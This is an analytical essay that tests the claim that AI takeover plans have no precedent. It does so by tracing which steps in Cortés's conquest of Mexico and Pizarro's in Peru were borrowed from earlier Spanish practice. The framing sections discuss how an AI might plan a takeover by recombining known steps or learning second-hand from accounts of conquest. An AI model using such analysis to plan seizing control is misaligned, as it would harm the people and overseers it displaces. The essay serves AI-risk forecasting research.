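# Conquests, coups and company takeovers as chains of familiar steps, and what they imply for AI takeover plans

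## The claim that AI takeover plans have no precedent, and how to test it on history

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or a group of people relying on one, gains control of a state or the whole world against the will of whoever held it before. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, partly because they disagree about whether an AI could plan one. The leading AI systems learn mostly from human-written text. Nobody has ever taken over the world, with or without AI, so no text contains a plan that worked. Some sceptics therefore make the no-precedent claim, which is that an AI trained on human records could not plan a takeover at all.

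People have seized power many times on a smaller scale than an AI takeover, often from a weak starting position, and their cases offer a way to check what such planning takes. Seizing power here means gaining control of a state, territory or organisation against the will of those who held it. That covers conquests, coups, fights for control of companies, and self-coups, in which a sitting leader takes powers that the constitution denies the office. Each attempt is a chain of steps, or moves, taken in order. A step is a single action with its own aim, such as winning an ally or capturing a treasury. If successful conquerors and plotters had nearly always seen the whole chain somewhere before, history would support the no-precedent claim. The claim loses its main premise, at least for human planners, if they built new chains out of steps they already knew.

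### Why a text predictor might stick to familiar plans

The systems in question are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their training data is an enormous amount of text, including books, articles, web pages and computer code. During training, the program processes the start of a passage and computes the probability of each possible next word (strictly, each token, which is a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the word that actually came next more probable. After a vast number of these rounds, the program can write by picking a probable next word, adding it to the text and repeating. Later, people rate its answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer they liked more common.

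*Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026), a paper in the management journal *Strategy Science*, makes a detailed case for pessimism about this process. The paper is about business strategy, and applying it to seizures of power extends its argument. McBride argues that models assign a high probability to whatever occurs often in the training data and a probability close to zero to rare ideas, most of which are then excluded by the usual methods of picking the next word. The output therefore drifts towards the average of what people have already said, which is the "mean" of the title. McBride relies on tests that McCoy and colleagues ran in 2023. Models of that time could decode a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, a version common on the internet, but failed when the shift was 2 or 8 places, although the rule is the same.

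McBride argues that breakthroughs are the task such a machine is worst at, because they contradict several common beliefs at once. The main example is the 2007 iPhone, which dropped the keyboard, sealed in the battery, used glass for the screen and ran something close to a desktop operating system, all against the industry's consensus. A language model trained on text from 2006 would have proposed a better BlackBerry. Telling the model to ignore the consensus would help only if the user knew which common beliefs to reject, which is the hard part. McBride concludes that models with the current architecture "will never make scientific or strategic breakthroughs".

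The strongest form of the no-precedent claim applies this argument to takeovers. A working plan would be an extreme outlier. The training data holds no example of one, and wherever the plan had to depart from common practice, the model's probabilities would favor the usual step. The separate steps are all in the history books, but that doesn't obviously help. The management scholar Teppo Felin makes this point in Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026), *Can AI Do Strategy?*, a set of short essays from a conference debate. Recombination means putting known steps together in a new order or setting. There are astronomically many possible combinations and nearly all of them are useless, so a planner needs a way to pick out the few worth trying. Felin thinks that people do this with theories about what causes what, and that a system built on past correlations has no equivalent. This objection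 seems harder to answer than the one about frequency.

McBride's "never" held for about half a year, until OpenAI announced an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October 2026. This is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then arguably the biggest open question in mathematics. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that this one needed none, and quotes the number theorist Alexander Dunn calling it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, in a generalised form. Anthropic's models had produced the proof, along with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

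So the architecture does not rule out breakthroughs. But mathematics is a favourable case, because a computer can check a proof and a model can fail thousands of times in private with little consequence. Felipe Csaszar, who takes the optimistic side in the same debate, concedes that strategy lacks this kind of feedback. A chess program learns from wins and losses, but a planner has no comparable way to learn whether a scheme for winning over a general would have worked.

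McBride also concedes that language models are good at analogy and at what the philosopher Margaret Boden calls combinatorial creativity, which mixes familiar ideas. Boden distinguishes this from transformational creativity, which changes the rules about what ideas are possible. The dispute is therefore about which kind of creativity a seizure of power requires. (McBride also worries that small errors pile up in long plans, but that would apply to a plan with any number of precedents.) Karim Lakhani, another contributor to the debate, holds that most strategy is recombination and points out that the Wright brothers built on thirty years of other people's research and failures. That is a generalisation about innovation and business, and it may or may not hold for conquests and coups.

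### Steps, chains and actors

"There is no precedent" can mean at least three things, and people on both sides slide between them.

The claim that AI takeover plans have no precedent can mean that they include at least one step that nobody has ever taken. This version is the easiest to test and probably the hardest to defend, since the sceptic has to name the step. People have long deceived rulers, bought officers' loyalty and cut capitals' communications, and accounts of all three are in the training data.

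The claim that AI takeover plans have no precedent can also mean that nobody has put the steps together in this order for this purpose. Felin's objection applies fully to this reading. Historical cases are also most informative here, because we can ask where earlier chains of steps came from. Some actors had an earlier chain that they could copy as a whole with adjustments, while others plainly did not.

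The claim can also mean that the situation and the actor are new, whatever the plan looks like. That is true, but it is less clear what follows from it. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a collection of comparison cases for forecasters, accepts that AI with general abilities above the human level is "in a real sense unprecedented" but looks for analogies anyway. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire even though he set out with only rumours to go on and no earlier Spanish war in central Mexico to learn from. But he was dealing with other human beings and had a lifetime's experience of fear, pride and greed, while a language model's knowledge of them comes from text.

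A sceptic may first claim that the steps in an AI takeover plan have no precedent, then that the chain of steps has none, and finally that an AI carrying them out has none. Each claim is easier to defend than the last but less informative, because any event is unprecedented if described in enough detail, including every conquest that succeeded.

### Two ways of using conquerors as evidence

Writers worried about AI have used history mainly in two ways. One is to study a few cases and ask how large an advantage the winners had, as Kokotajlo (2020) did in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, a short essay for the research group AI Impacts. The essay argues against the view that one actor can take over the world only with more power than everyone else combined, which Kokotajlo had heard from several people, including Katja Grace of AI Impacts and the AI safety researcher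 Paul Christiano. On that view, an AI would have to start out with the resources of a major state or outgrow the rest of the world for a while. This is a different argument from the claim that AI takeover plans have no precedent.

Kokotajlo answered this claim with three expeditions from the early sixteenth century. Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, and Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory with 168. The third expedition was Afonso de Albuquerque's. In 1506 he helped the king of Portugal devise a plan to capture the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, fought opponents who in several battles had more cannon than he did, and depended heavily on local allies. Neither plague nor civil war helped him. Kokotajlo counts the plan as complete by 1513. He concludes that a small force can occasionally take large regions quickly,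 even when it knows little about the place, quarrels internally, and has only slightly better technology and cunning than its opponents.

Kokotajlo does not think technology alone explains the conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better. He guesses that the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, gained from experience. The Portuguese had been taking ports and building forts around Africa for more than a century. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro, he writes, "presumably" learned from Cortés.

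Kokotajlo says that he is no historian and had not studied the cases in detail. After readers objected that he had neglected disease, he added a caveat limiting the lesson to times of chaos, but he withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. A more important problem here is that the appeal to experience partly helps the sceptics. If the conquistadors won because they had done this sort of thing before, an actor that has never done it lacks the advantage that decided the outcome. Kokotajlo grants that presumably no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but answers that greater intelligence might substitute for experience. That is possible, but the three cases don't show it, because by his own account the winners had experience. Another answer is that experience can be second-hand. A language model has processed a great many accounts of conquests, and whether accounts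 are enough depends on how the historical actors learned, which one can look up.

The other way to use history is to collect many precedents. A catalogue from January 2026 lists thirteen ways in which superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, could go wrong, and pairs each with real events. Its many examples of takeover include the Norman conquest of England, the Bolsheviks, who occupied Petrograd's telephone exchanges, bridges and railway stations in 1917, and the Manchus, whom a Ming general let through the Great Wall in 1644 as allies against a rebel army. With so many cases, it is hard to argue that takeovers by small or initially weaker parties are flukes. The catalogue is much weaker evidence about planning, because its author draws the parallels after the fact, and a parallel does not show that anyone borrowed from an earlier case. Some entries, such as rats overrunning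 islands and a tumour diverting the body's blood supply, involve no planner at all.

### What to ask of each case

The no-precedent claim depends on what people knew before they acted and how they turned that knowledge into a plan. Neither approach addresses this, but three questions do, and they apply equally to failed and successful attempts.

A step counts as precedented if the actor, or people the actor learned from, had already seen it, done it or read about it. The evidence for this comes in three grades. The strongest is documented borrowing, where a letter, a memoir or a witness connects the step to its model. In the middle grade, the step was known in the actor's circle, so the actor very likely knew of it, but no source shows the connection. The weakest is a resemblance that only a later reader has noticed. Kokotajlo's claim about Pizarro, which he qualifies with "presumably", has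 middle-grade support at best.

A historical case may have been new in the move itself, the setting, the scale or the order. McBride's example of the iPhone shows why it is useful to distinguish these. Desktop operating systems were already familiar on desktops and multi-touch screens existed in research laboratories, but the toughened glass had to be put into mass production within six months. Most of the novelty came from moving known parts to a new setting and combining them, and McBride even describes the phone as a set of unlikely ideas joined in one product. Whether one calls that a breakthrough or a recombination greatly affects what one expects of a language model.

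An actor can settle on the order of steps in three ways: by copying a template, by trial and feedback, or by prediction. Trial and feedback means taking one step, seeing how others react and choosing the next step accordingly. The most demanding form of prediction is counterfactual simulation, which means working out in advance what would follow from actions nobody has yet tried. Copying requires a good record of the past, which language models have. Trial and feedback requires opportunities to act and the ability to survive mistakes. McBride and Felin expect models to fail at prediction, so their case is strongest if successful seizures of power turn out to have depended on long chains of steps that someone worked out beforehand.

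Evidence about the order of the steps tends to be the weakest. Winners write memoirs and can easily present improvisation as foresight, so a claim to have planned everything needs support from documents written before the outcome was known. Background conditions, which the actor did not create, also need separate treatment, because a mediocre plan can succeed when an epidemic, a civil war, a weak state or another such circumstance is favourable enough.

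## Cortés in Mexico, 1519–1521

In February 1519 Cortés sailed from Cuba with about 500 men and sixteen horses. In August 1521 he accepted the surrender of Tenochtitlan, a city on a lake island where Mexico City now stands. The city's people, the Mexica, had dominated the Aztec empire, a network of states that paid them tribute. No European had conquered anything like it, so Cortés's plan to seize power seems at first to have had no precedent.

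Restall (2016), in *Moses, Caesar, Hero, Anti-hero*, argues that Cortés was neither exceptional nor in control of events. His earlier book, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), described Cortés's best-known techniques as standard procedure, including legal manoeuvres, the use of interpreters and allies, displays of violence and the seizure of the ruler. The Spaniards could draw on experience from three earlier conquests. The first was the Reconquest, the centuries of intermittent war in which Christian kingdoms took Iberia from Muslim rulers, ending at Granada in 1492. The second was Castile's conquest of the Canary Islands, off north-west Africa, which began in 1402 and took about a hundred years. The most recent was the occupation of the Caribbean, which started with Hispaniola (now Haiti and the Dominican Republic) in the 1490s and reached Cuba in 1511.

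Cortés himself had little part in the earlier Caribbean conquests. According to *El marco antillano como antecedente a la conquista de México-Tenochtitlan, 1492-1521* (Gómez Velázquez, 2022), he settled in Hispaniola in 1506, too late for a valuable grant of indigenous labour, and found work in a notary's office. He joined the conquest of Cuba as secretary to its commander, Diego Velázquez, and had never been in a battle before. Many of his men had no more military training than he did. *Patterns in Early Spanish Overseas Expansion* (Kicza, 1992) describes such expeditions as companies of artisans, merchants, sailors and notaries, few of them former soldiers, who took shares in the proceeds. Kokotajlo credits the conquistadors' success to experience. He is right about the Spaniards in the Caribbean as a group, but Cortés must have learned much of what he knew about conquest from others.

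### Veracruz

Velázquez, by now governor of Cuba, sponsored the expedition, and historians disagree about what he wanted from it. Hennessy (1993), in *The Nature of the Conquest and the Conquistadors*, thinks that Velázquez wanted trade and that Cortés wanted to settle, and so broke with him. Gómez Velázquez points out that the governor's instructions told Cortés to have the inhabitants submit to the king and did not forbid settlement. Either way, Cortés stood to gain much more by answering to the king alone.

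Cortés escaped Velázquez's authority without formally rebelling, by founding a town. The expedition landed on the Gulf coast in April 1519, and within about three months the men had founded Villa Rica de la Vera Cruz and chosen a town council from among themselves. A Castilian town could deal directly with the crown. The council declared that the authority Cortés held from Velázquez had lapsed and appointed him captain and chief justice in the king's name. In July it sent two agents to Spain with treasure and a letter.

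Kicza calls this the normal course of events. When an expedition found rich territory, its members repudiated the governor who had sponsored them, founded a town so that they could do so in proper legal form, and sent an emissary to court. The king usually confirmed the successful leader because he could do little else. Kicza's generalisation covers the whole period up to the mid-sixteenth century, so some of the expeditions it draws on may have copied Cortés. But Spaniards at Darién, on the Caribbean coast of what is now Colombia, had already done much the same in 1510. They founded a town, elected Vasco Núñez de Balboa as one of its magistrates, and soon turned away Diego de Nicuesa, the governor with a legal claim to the area. The king then made Balboa acting governor. Gómez Velázquez mentions that Cortés had himself tried to join the expedition of Nicuesa and Alonso de Ojeda to the mainland.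 He very likely knew what had happened at Darién, so the case is middle-grade evidence that he borrowed the method.

The idea of settling the Mexican coast also predated Cortés. Velázquez had sent expeditions under Francisco Hernández de Córdoba in 1517 and Juan de Grijalva in 1518. According to Bernal Díaz del Castillo, a soldier who wrote a memoir of the conquest, Grijalva wanted to stay, but his captains refused because there were too many local warriors and the men were exhausted. Cortés concluded that the earlier expeditions had been too small and went into debt to equip a larger one.

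### Interpreters and allies

The use of interpreters is the clearest case of documented borrowing. Hernández de Córdoba's men captured two Maya in Yucatán in 1517 and baptised them Julián and Melchor. In Cuba, Velázquez questioned them about gold, and Grijalva then took them back to Yucatán as interpreters. Julián died before Cortés sailed, but Melchor went with the expedition. With Melchor's help, Cortés learned of two Spaniards who had been living among the Maya since a shipwreck in 1511. One of them, Gerónimo de Aguilar, joined him.

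Aguilar spoke Maya but not Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica. After losing a battle, the rulers of Tabasco gave Cortés a group of enslaved women. One of them, Malintzin, spoke both languages, so she could translate from Nahuatl into Maya and Aguilar from Maya into Spanish. Looking for interpreters was routine by 1519, but Cortés was lucky to find these two within weeks of each other.

The people of Cempoala, a city near Veracruz, resented paying tribute to the Mexica. Cortés encouraged them to arrest the tribute collectors sent by the Mexica ruler, Moctezuma, then secretly freed some of the collectors to carry friendly messages to Moctezuma. The Cempoalans had now rebelled and needed Cortés's protection, while he could still pose as Moctezuma's friend. In August he marched inland with some 300 Spaniards and a larger number of Cempoalan warriors and porters.

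Spaniards had long used allies from among the peoples they were conquering. García de Gabiola (2019), in *La conquista de las Canarias*, describes how Castilians captured the regent of Gran Canaria, Thenesor Semidán, in 1482, baptised him as Fernando Guanarteme and sent him back to fight for them with between 200 and 500 warriors. On Gran Canaria and Tenerife, indigenous allies eventually made up between a third and half of the royal forces. In the Caribbean, people from one province of Hispaniola also helped the Spaniards put down a revolt in another, according to Espino López (2012) in *Granada, Canarias, América*. The evidence that the practice was borrowed is again of moderate strength.

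Tlaxcala, an independent state at war with the Mexica, at first tried to destroy the newcomers. Cortés told the king that before fighting in September, he had his interpreters deliver the *requerimiento*, a legal text in use since 1513, in front of a notary. It called on indigenous people to accept Spanish rule and Christianity, and blamed them for the war if they refused. Cortés certainly borrowed this step, because he was following an official script.

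During the same campaign, Cortés cut off the hands of Tlaxcalans he suspected of spying and sent the men back to their leaders. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas described the same punishment in Hispaniola, where Spaniards told mutilated captives to carry the "letters" to their lords. Espino López traces how the number of victims in Mexico shrank as others retold the story: fifty in Cortés's letter, seventeen in Díaz (some of whom lost only their thumbs), and seven in Antonio de Herrera's later chronicle, plus others who lost their thumbs.

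After about three weeks, the Tlaxcalan leaders made peace. They had failed to beat the Spaniards without unacceptable losses, and could now turn them against an older enemy, the Mexica. This was Cortés's most important alliance, and it depended on the Tlaxcalans' decision as much as on anything he did.

### Cholula and the holding of Moctezuma

In October 1519 the army entered Cholula, a large city allied with the Mexica. Cortés called its leading men together in a courtyard, accused them of preparing an ambush and had them killed, while Tlaxcalans attacked the rest of the city. By his own estimate, more than 3,000 people died within a few hours. He then told Moctezuma's envoys that the city's leaders had blamed Moctezuma for the plot, according to a passage of his letter reproduced in *Moctezuma Asks Spaniards to Stay Put* (Fitch, 2004). He claimed to find this hard to believe of so great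 a ruler, but immediately accused Moctezuma of breaking his word.

Sixteen years earlier Nicolás de Ovando, the governor of Hispaniola, had done much the same in the province of Xaragua. With 300 foot soldiers and 70 horsemen, he lured about eighty local lords into a house and burned them alive while his men killed people outside. He too alleged a conspiracy, though Las Casas says he opened the treason proceedings only months later. Espino López, drawing on Las Casas, writes that Spaniards generally seized the chiefs, treated resisters with extreme cruelty, and carried out one great massacre early on, because they were always outnumbered and needed people to fear them. Cortés later worked for years for Diego Velázquez, who had led one of the punitive campaigns that followed Xaragua, and must have heard about the massacre. The evidence that he borrowed the method is therefore at the upper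 end of the middle grade.

But Xaragua does not explain why Cortés chose Cholula. The city had recently sided with the Mexica after a period of friendship with Tlaxcala, and Tlaxcalans were among those who warned Cortés of a trap. They had their own reasons for wanting Cholula's leaders dead, whether or not there was a plot.

Cortés reached Tenochtitlan on 8 November. Within about a week, by his account, he had moved Moctezuma into the Spanish quarters under guard, and for the next six months he gave orders through him. Kicza thinks this was an established practice, though later writers found it the most astonishing step of the conquest. He argues that from the Canaries onwards the Spanish usually captured the local headman and ruled through him, and that the chroniclers treat the seizure of Moctezuma as an accepted major step rather than a great innovation. The conquerors of Lanzarote had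 captured its king in 1404 and made him an ally. But Tenochtitlan was a city of perhaps 200,000 people, which the Spaniards could leave only along causeways with removable bridges. Invaders who failed to control a small island through a hostage could retreat to their ships, whereas the Spaniards in Tenochtitlan depended for their safety entirely on Moctezuma, who was useful only while his subjects obeyed him.

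In the *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V*, dated 30 October 1520, Cortés says he had promised in an earlier letter to take Moctezuma captive, kill him or make him subject to the crown. If he did, he had chosen his main objective before he left the coast. But the earlier letter is lost, and by October 1520 he had good reason to present himself as having a plan.

### Narváez and the flight

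In the spring of 1520 Velázquez sent Pánfilo de Narváez with 800 men or more to arrest Cortés, who had well under half as many. Cortés left a garrison of about a hundred in Tenochtitlan under Pedro de Alvarado and hurried to the coast. He sent agents with gold to win over some of Narváez's officers, attacked the camp at Cempoala on a rainy night in late May, and captured Narváez. Most of the defeated army then joined Cortés.

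Spanish commanders had turned on each other before. García de Gabiola recounts that on Gran Canaria in the late 1470s, the other officers put the commander Juan Rejón in chains and shipped him home. Rejón talked his way back into favour, returned with 400 men and executed the rival who had replaced him. This is only a resemblance, since nobody needed an example from the Canaries to think of bribing an opponent's officers and attacking at night. More importantly, Cortés could not have planned this step, because the largest reinforcement he ever received came from an enemy who meant to arrest him.

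While Cortés was away, Alvarado attacked a crowd of unarmed nobles during a religious festival, saying that they were about to revolt. The same method had worked at Xaragua and Cholula, but this time the city rose and besieged the garrison. Cortés got back in with more than a thousand Spaniards in late June, but Moctezuma could no longer calm the crowds. Moctezuma died within days, and Spanish and indigenous accounts disagree about who killed him. The attack nearly ruined the whole attempt because the Spaniards were already surrounded and already held the ruler whose authority protected them.

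Cortés had foreseen that the Mexica might cut the causeways. Fitch (2004) explains in *Cortes Constructs Brigantines as Crucial Weapon* that Cortés had built several brigantines, small ships with sails and oars, soon after his arrival, but the Mexica destroyed them before he could use them. On the night of 30 June the Spaniards tried to escape westwards with a portable wooden bridge. It got stuck at the first gap, and men drowned or died fighting at the next ones. Cortés told the king that he had lost 150 Spaniards. Díaz, who was there, put the dead at more than 860 over the following days.

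About a week later a large army caught up with the survivors near Otumba. Cortés and a few horsemen charged its commander, and when he fell the attack broke up. García de Gabiola says, without citing a document, that Cortés copied this from Pedro de Vera, who in 1481 rode at the Canarian war leader Doramas, expecting the islanders to scatter without him. A cavalryman could easily think of charging a conspicuous commander without an example to copy, so this is the weakest grade of evidence.

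### The siege and the ships carried overland

The survivors headed for Tlaxcala. Its lords took them in, though they could have killed them and at least one faction wanted to side with the Mexica. The lords later said that Cortés had promised them a share of the spoils and freedom from tribute. Over the next months the allies conquered the towns around the lake, while smallpox spread through Tenochtitlan. By the end of the year Cortés had his headquarters in Texcoco, the second city of the empire, where one side in a disputed succession welcomed him. Prescott (1843), in *History of the Conquest of Mexico*, thought Cortés could hardly have chosen a better base, since it had food, craftsmen and easy communication with Tlaxcala.

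As long as the Mexica controlled the lake with their canoes, they could bring in supplies and attack anyone on the causeways from both sides. Cortés therefore had thirteen brigantines built in Tlaxcala, out of reach of the Mexica. The builders used local timber and the iron, sails and rigging saved from the ships that the Spaniards had deliberately run aground at Veracruz in 1519. Early in 1521 thousands of Tlaxcalan porters carried the parts nearly twenty leagues over the mountains, and workers from Texcoco dug a canal to launch the finished ships.

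Ships had been moved overland before, although Cortés called this transport a marvellous thing that few had seen or even heard of. In 1439 the Venetians hauled a fleet of galleys and smaller boats over the mountains to Lake Garda to fight the Milanese who held it. In 1502 the Spanish general Gonzalo Fernández de Córdoba had ships dragged across land into the inner harbour of Taranto, in southern Italy. The nearest parallel in time and place came around 1517, when Balboa forced indigenous porters to carry ship timbers across the isthmus of Panama so that he could assemble brigantines on the Pacific side. Many of the porters died, and much of the wood proved useless. Cortés was living in Cuba at the time, and news travelled constantly between Panama and the islands, so he could have heard of it. This too is middle-grade evidence.

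Carrying ships overland and fighting from brigantines had both been done before, but using a prefabricated fleet to let infantry fight along causeways in the middle of a lake looks new. This part of the campaign also has the best evidence of planning. In the Second Letter, written ten months before the city fell, Cortés told the king that his men were making the planks and other parts for brigantines, which they would carry overland and assemble at the lake. He made this plan only after he had seen the Mexica burn ships built within their reach and had lost much of his army on a causeway that he couldn't protect from the water.

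The siege began in late May 1521 and lasted until 13 August. The allies cut the aqueduct, the brigantines stopped canoes bringing food, and columns advanced along the causeways, tearing down houses to fill the canals behind them. Besiegers everywhere cut off food and water, so Cortés need not have learned this from the war for Granada, which the Spaniards had also won by starving the city. Espino López describes how Castilian armies spent years destroying the crops around Granada before it surrendered, and many of Cortés's men would have heard about that war from their fathers.

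The besieging army was overwhelmingly indigenous. Cortés employed 1,822 Europeans over the whole conquest, by Espino López's count, and never all at once. Tlaxcala, Cholula, Huexotzinco, Chalco, Xochimilco, Texcoco and others supplied tens of thousands of warriors, labourers and porters. Historians have long known this. Prescott, who admired Cortés, wrote that "the Indian empire was in a manner conquered by Indians".

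### Precedents the Spaniards dropped

The conquerors adapted the methods they knew. Kicza distinguishes two patterns in Spanish expansion. Merchants from the southern ports, often working with Genoese firms, preferred small trading bases with few settlers, like those of the Portuguese in Africa. Men from the interior followed the Reconquest pattern of occupying land, settling on it and living from the labour of its inhabitants. The two patterns competed in the Canaries and the Caribbean. On the mainland, the trading-base model largely disappeared, and settlers and colonial merchants took over much of the funding from the European merchant houses. Kicza attributes the change to the large populations and great wealth the Spaniards found there.

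Cortés could also learn from an earlier failure. Hennessy sees his insistence on settlement as a reaction to the Caribbean, where the first colonists had chased quick profits from gold with enslaved labour. By 1519 the indigenous population of Hispaniola had collapsed. Gómez Velázquez quotes a biographer who thinks Cortés concluded from this that a colony's prosperity depends on indigenous labour, and that overwork and brutality destroy it. He still imposed forced labour in Mexico. But earlier cases were useful to him partly as a record of what had gone wrong, and a planner with such a record can avoid repeating the most common mistake in it.

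### Who was in control

Restall argues that the traditional story rests on two assumptions, that Cortés was exceptional and that he controlled events. He thinks the war itself shows that both are wrong. Around two-thirds of the Spanish invaders died in it, along with a similar share of the indigenous communities involved, and Restall suggests that Cortés's greatest accomplishment was perhaps to survive.

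Most of the campaign supports Restall. Other Spaniards had already used the techniques of founding a town, relying on interpreters, taking a hostage and carrying out a massacre, and the turning points of 1520 took Cortés by surprise. Restall goes further and calls the image of a masterful Cortés "utterly absurd", but the siege counts against that claim. Cortés seems to have been the one who decided to build a fleet in the mountains and spend months isolating the city before attacking it. Hennessy accepts that the Reconquest and the Canaries served as models, but stresses that the enterprise was original because hardly any European power had tried to build an empire so far from home. Both can be right, because Restall is talking mainly about the methods and Hennessy about the scale and distance.

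The local divisions existed before Cortés landed, and each group that allied with the Spaniards used them for its own purpose. Cempoala wanted to stop paying tribute, Tlaxcala wanted to defeat its main enemy, and the faction in Texcoco wanted the throne. Writers have nonetheless traditionally credited Cortés with a strategy of "divide and rule". Some have traced it to Machiavelli's *The Prince*, which was first printed in 1532, eleven years after Tenochtitlan fell, though Restall allows that similar ideas may have reached Cuba earlier.

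They also had a precedent that no Spaniard knew when the expedition landed. Around 1428, Tenochtitlan, Texcoco and their allies had joined forces to destroy Azcapotzalco, then the leading power in the valley. The Aztec empire began with that victory. The nobles of Texcoco certainly remembered it, so the war of 1521 may have looked to them like a familiar kind of war with unusual new partners. If this is right, the conquest was the joint result of several groups taking steps that made sense to them from their own experience, and no single person worked out the whole chain in advance.

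### How Cortés's letters shaped the story

The impression of a master plan comes largely from Cortés himself. When he wrote to the king, he had defied his superior, Diego Velázquez, and might face trial for it. Hennessy describes the letters as an appeal over Velázquez's head, which had to reach the king before Velázquez could secure the right of conquest. Cortés needed to appear loyal, competent and in command, and to make setbacks look like the result of other people's treachery.

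His account of Moctezuma served the same purpose. In the Second Letter, Moctezuma says in a speech that his people have long expected the descendants of a departed lord to return and rule them, and he accepts the king of Spain as that lord. If he said this, the Mexica were already the king's subjects when they drove the Spaniards out, and the war against them was meant to suppress a revolt. Cortés wrote the letter four months after the Spaniards fled, when he badly needed such an argument. Gómez Velázquez takes seriously the idea that indigenous people saw the Spaniards as divine, and notes that Columbus had reported something similar in 1492. One could equally conclude that Spaniards had learned to tell this story about themselves, and that Cortés's justification therefore had a precedent too.

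Restall traces the influence of the Second Letter from its publication in Seville in 1522. Francisco López de Gómara, who became Cortés's secretary and chaplain, based his history of the conquest mainly on the letters, and the book was also a glorifying biography of Cortés. It came out in 1552, and by the end of the century there were ten Italian editions, nine French and two English. Later bestsellers, down to Prescott's, kept the same outline, in which one commander foresees and directs everything. Even hostile writers mostly kept it but turned the hero into a villain. The story makes Cortés look like a better planner than he was, and through such books it has also entered the training data of language models.

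Indigenous authors had their own reasons to embellish the record. In 1592 Diego Muñoz Camargo, the son of a conquistador and a Nahua mother, described a meeting in 1520 at which Cortés preached to the four lords of Tlaxcala and they accepted baptism. Restall thinks Muñoz Camargo combined imagination with local tradition. The scene flattered both sides by presenting Cortés as a missionary and Tlaxcala as the first Christian state in Mexico.

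The legend also gave later adventurers a model. Thomas Nicholas, who translated Gómara into English in 1578, recommended the book to countrymen who hoped to make their own conquests, as a guide to the hardships they should expect and the qualities a captain would need.

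## Pizarro in Peru, 1532–1536, and the part played by epidemic and civil war

In 1532, eleven years after the fall of Tenochtitlan, Francisco Pizarro led 168 Spaniards into the Inca empire. It stretched along the Andes from what is now southern Colombia to Chile and had perhaps ten million inhabitants. A day after reaching the highland town of Cajamarca, Pizarro captured Atahualpa, who had just won a war for the throne. Within a year, Pizarro entered the capital, Cuzco.

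The order of events in Peru looks so much like that in Mexico that Pizarro is the obvious candidate for a conqueror working from a template. But the Incas had just been through an epidemic and a civil war, and some critics think these explain the result better than anything Pizarro knew.

### From Panama to Cajamarca

Pizarro had far more experience of conquest than Cortés had in 1519. Lakeman (2025), whose essay *Conquest of the Incas* is based mainly on a modern popular history, says Pizarro could not read and had spent about 25 years fighting, looting and enslaving people in the Caribbean and Central America. He settled at Darién and crossed the isthmus with Balboa in 1513. In 1524 he formed a partnership with another veteran, Diego de Almagro, to look for a rich kingdom rumoured to lie to the south. Bad weather and hunger ended their first voyage. On the second, Pizarro reached Tumbes,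 an Inca port in northern Peru, where local people gave him boys to train as interpreters.

Pizarro then went to Spain for permission, so he started with the royal authority that Cortés had obtained only afterwards. Prescott's *History of the Conquest of Peru* summarises the contract of 26 July 1529, which made Pizarro governor and captain-general of 200 leagues of territory for life. In return he had to raise 250 men within six months, take clergy with him and leave lawyers behind, while the crown risked almost nothing of its own.

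Pizarro broke many of the terms of his agreement with the crown. The anthropologist Covey points out in *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca* that Pizarro sailed from Spain without permission and with too few men, left Panama late, and went into the mountains instead of founding towns on the coast. Covey thinks the crown found all this easier to forgive once the ambush at Cajamarca had succeeded. Kings had treated Balboa and Cortés in much the same way.

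When Pizarro returned to Tumbes in 1532, he found it in ruins. An epidemic had killed the Inca ruler Huayna Capac and his chosen heir some years earlier, and two of Huayna Capac's other sons had gone to war over the succession. Huascar held Cuzco. Atahualpa, based in Quito in the north, had most of the experienced troops, and his generals had just defeated and captured Huascar.

### The ambush and the ransom

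Pizarro and Atahualpa exchanged messages while the Spaniards climbed towards Cajamarca. On arriving, Pizarro sent horsemen to the Inca camp, a few miles outside the town, with gifts and an offer to fight Atahualpa's enemies. Atahualpa gave the horsemen maize beer, which by Inca custom marked them as his subjects, and agreed to visit Pizarro the next day. Meanwhile, the other Spaniards were putting cannon on a platform in the town square and hiding horsemen in the buildings around it. The Spaniards estimated that the Inca army numbered at least 40,000. Covey mentions a witness who remembered Spaniards wetting themselves from fear that night.

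Late in the afternoon of 16 November, Atahualpa came into the square on a litter, with thousands of attendants who sang and swept the road in front of him. The Spaniards were nowhere in sight. A friar, Vicente de Valverde, came out and spoke to him about Christianity, and Atahualpa threw the friar's holy book to the ground. Pizarro gave the signal, the cannon fired and the horsemen charged. The Spaniards hacked at the litter-bearers until Pizarro could drag Atahualpa down, then massacred those who could not escape.

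In an account reproduced in History Weblog's *Pizarro Ambushes Incan Emperor* (2012), Pizarro's brother Hernando says he had agreed the signal for the ambush with the captain of artillery beforehand. He adds that the Indians were unarmed, so the Spaniards beat them without danger to themselves. Pizarro's only wound was a knife cut he got from one of his own men while shielding Atahualpa, whom he clearly wanted alive.

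Pizarro's secretary, Xeres, made the attack sound more like self-defence. In *Capture of an Inca King*, an extract from his 1534 chronicle, he reports a warning that the men at the front of the procession had slings and stones under their tunics, but he also says that no Indian raised a weapon against a Spaniard. The Spaniards had also justified massacres at Xaragua and Cholula by alleging plots.

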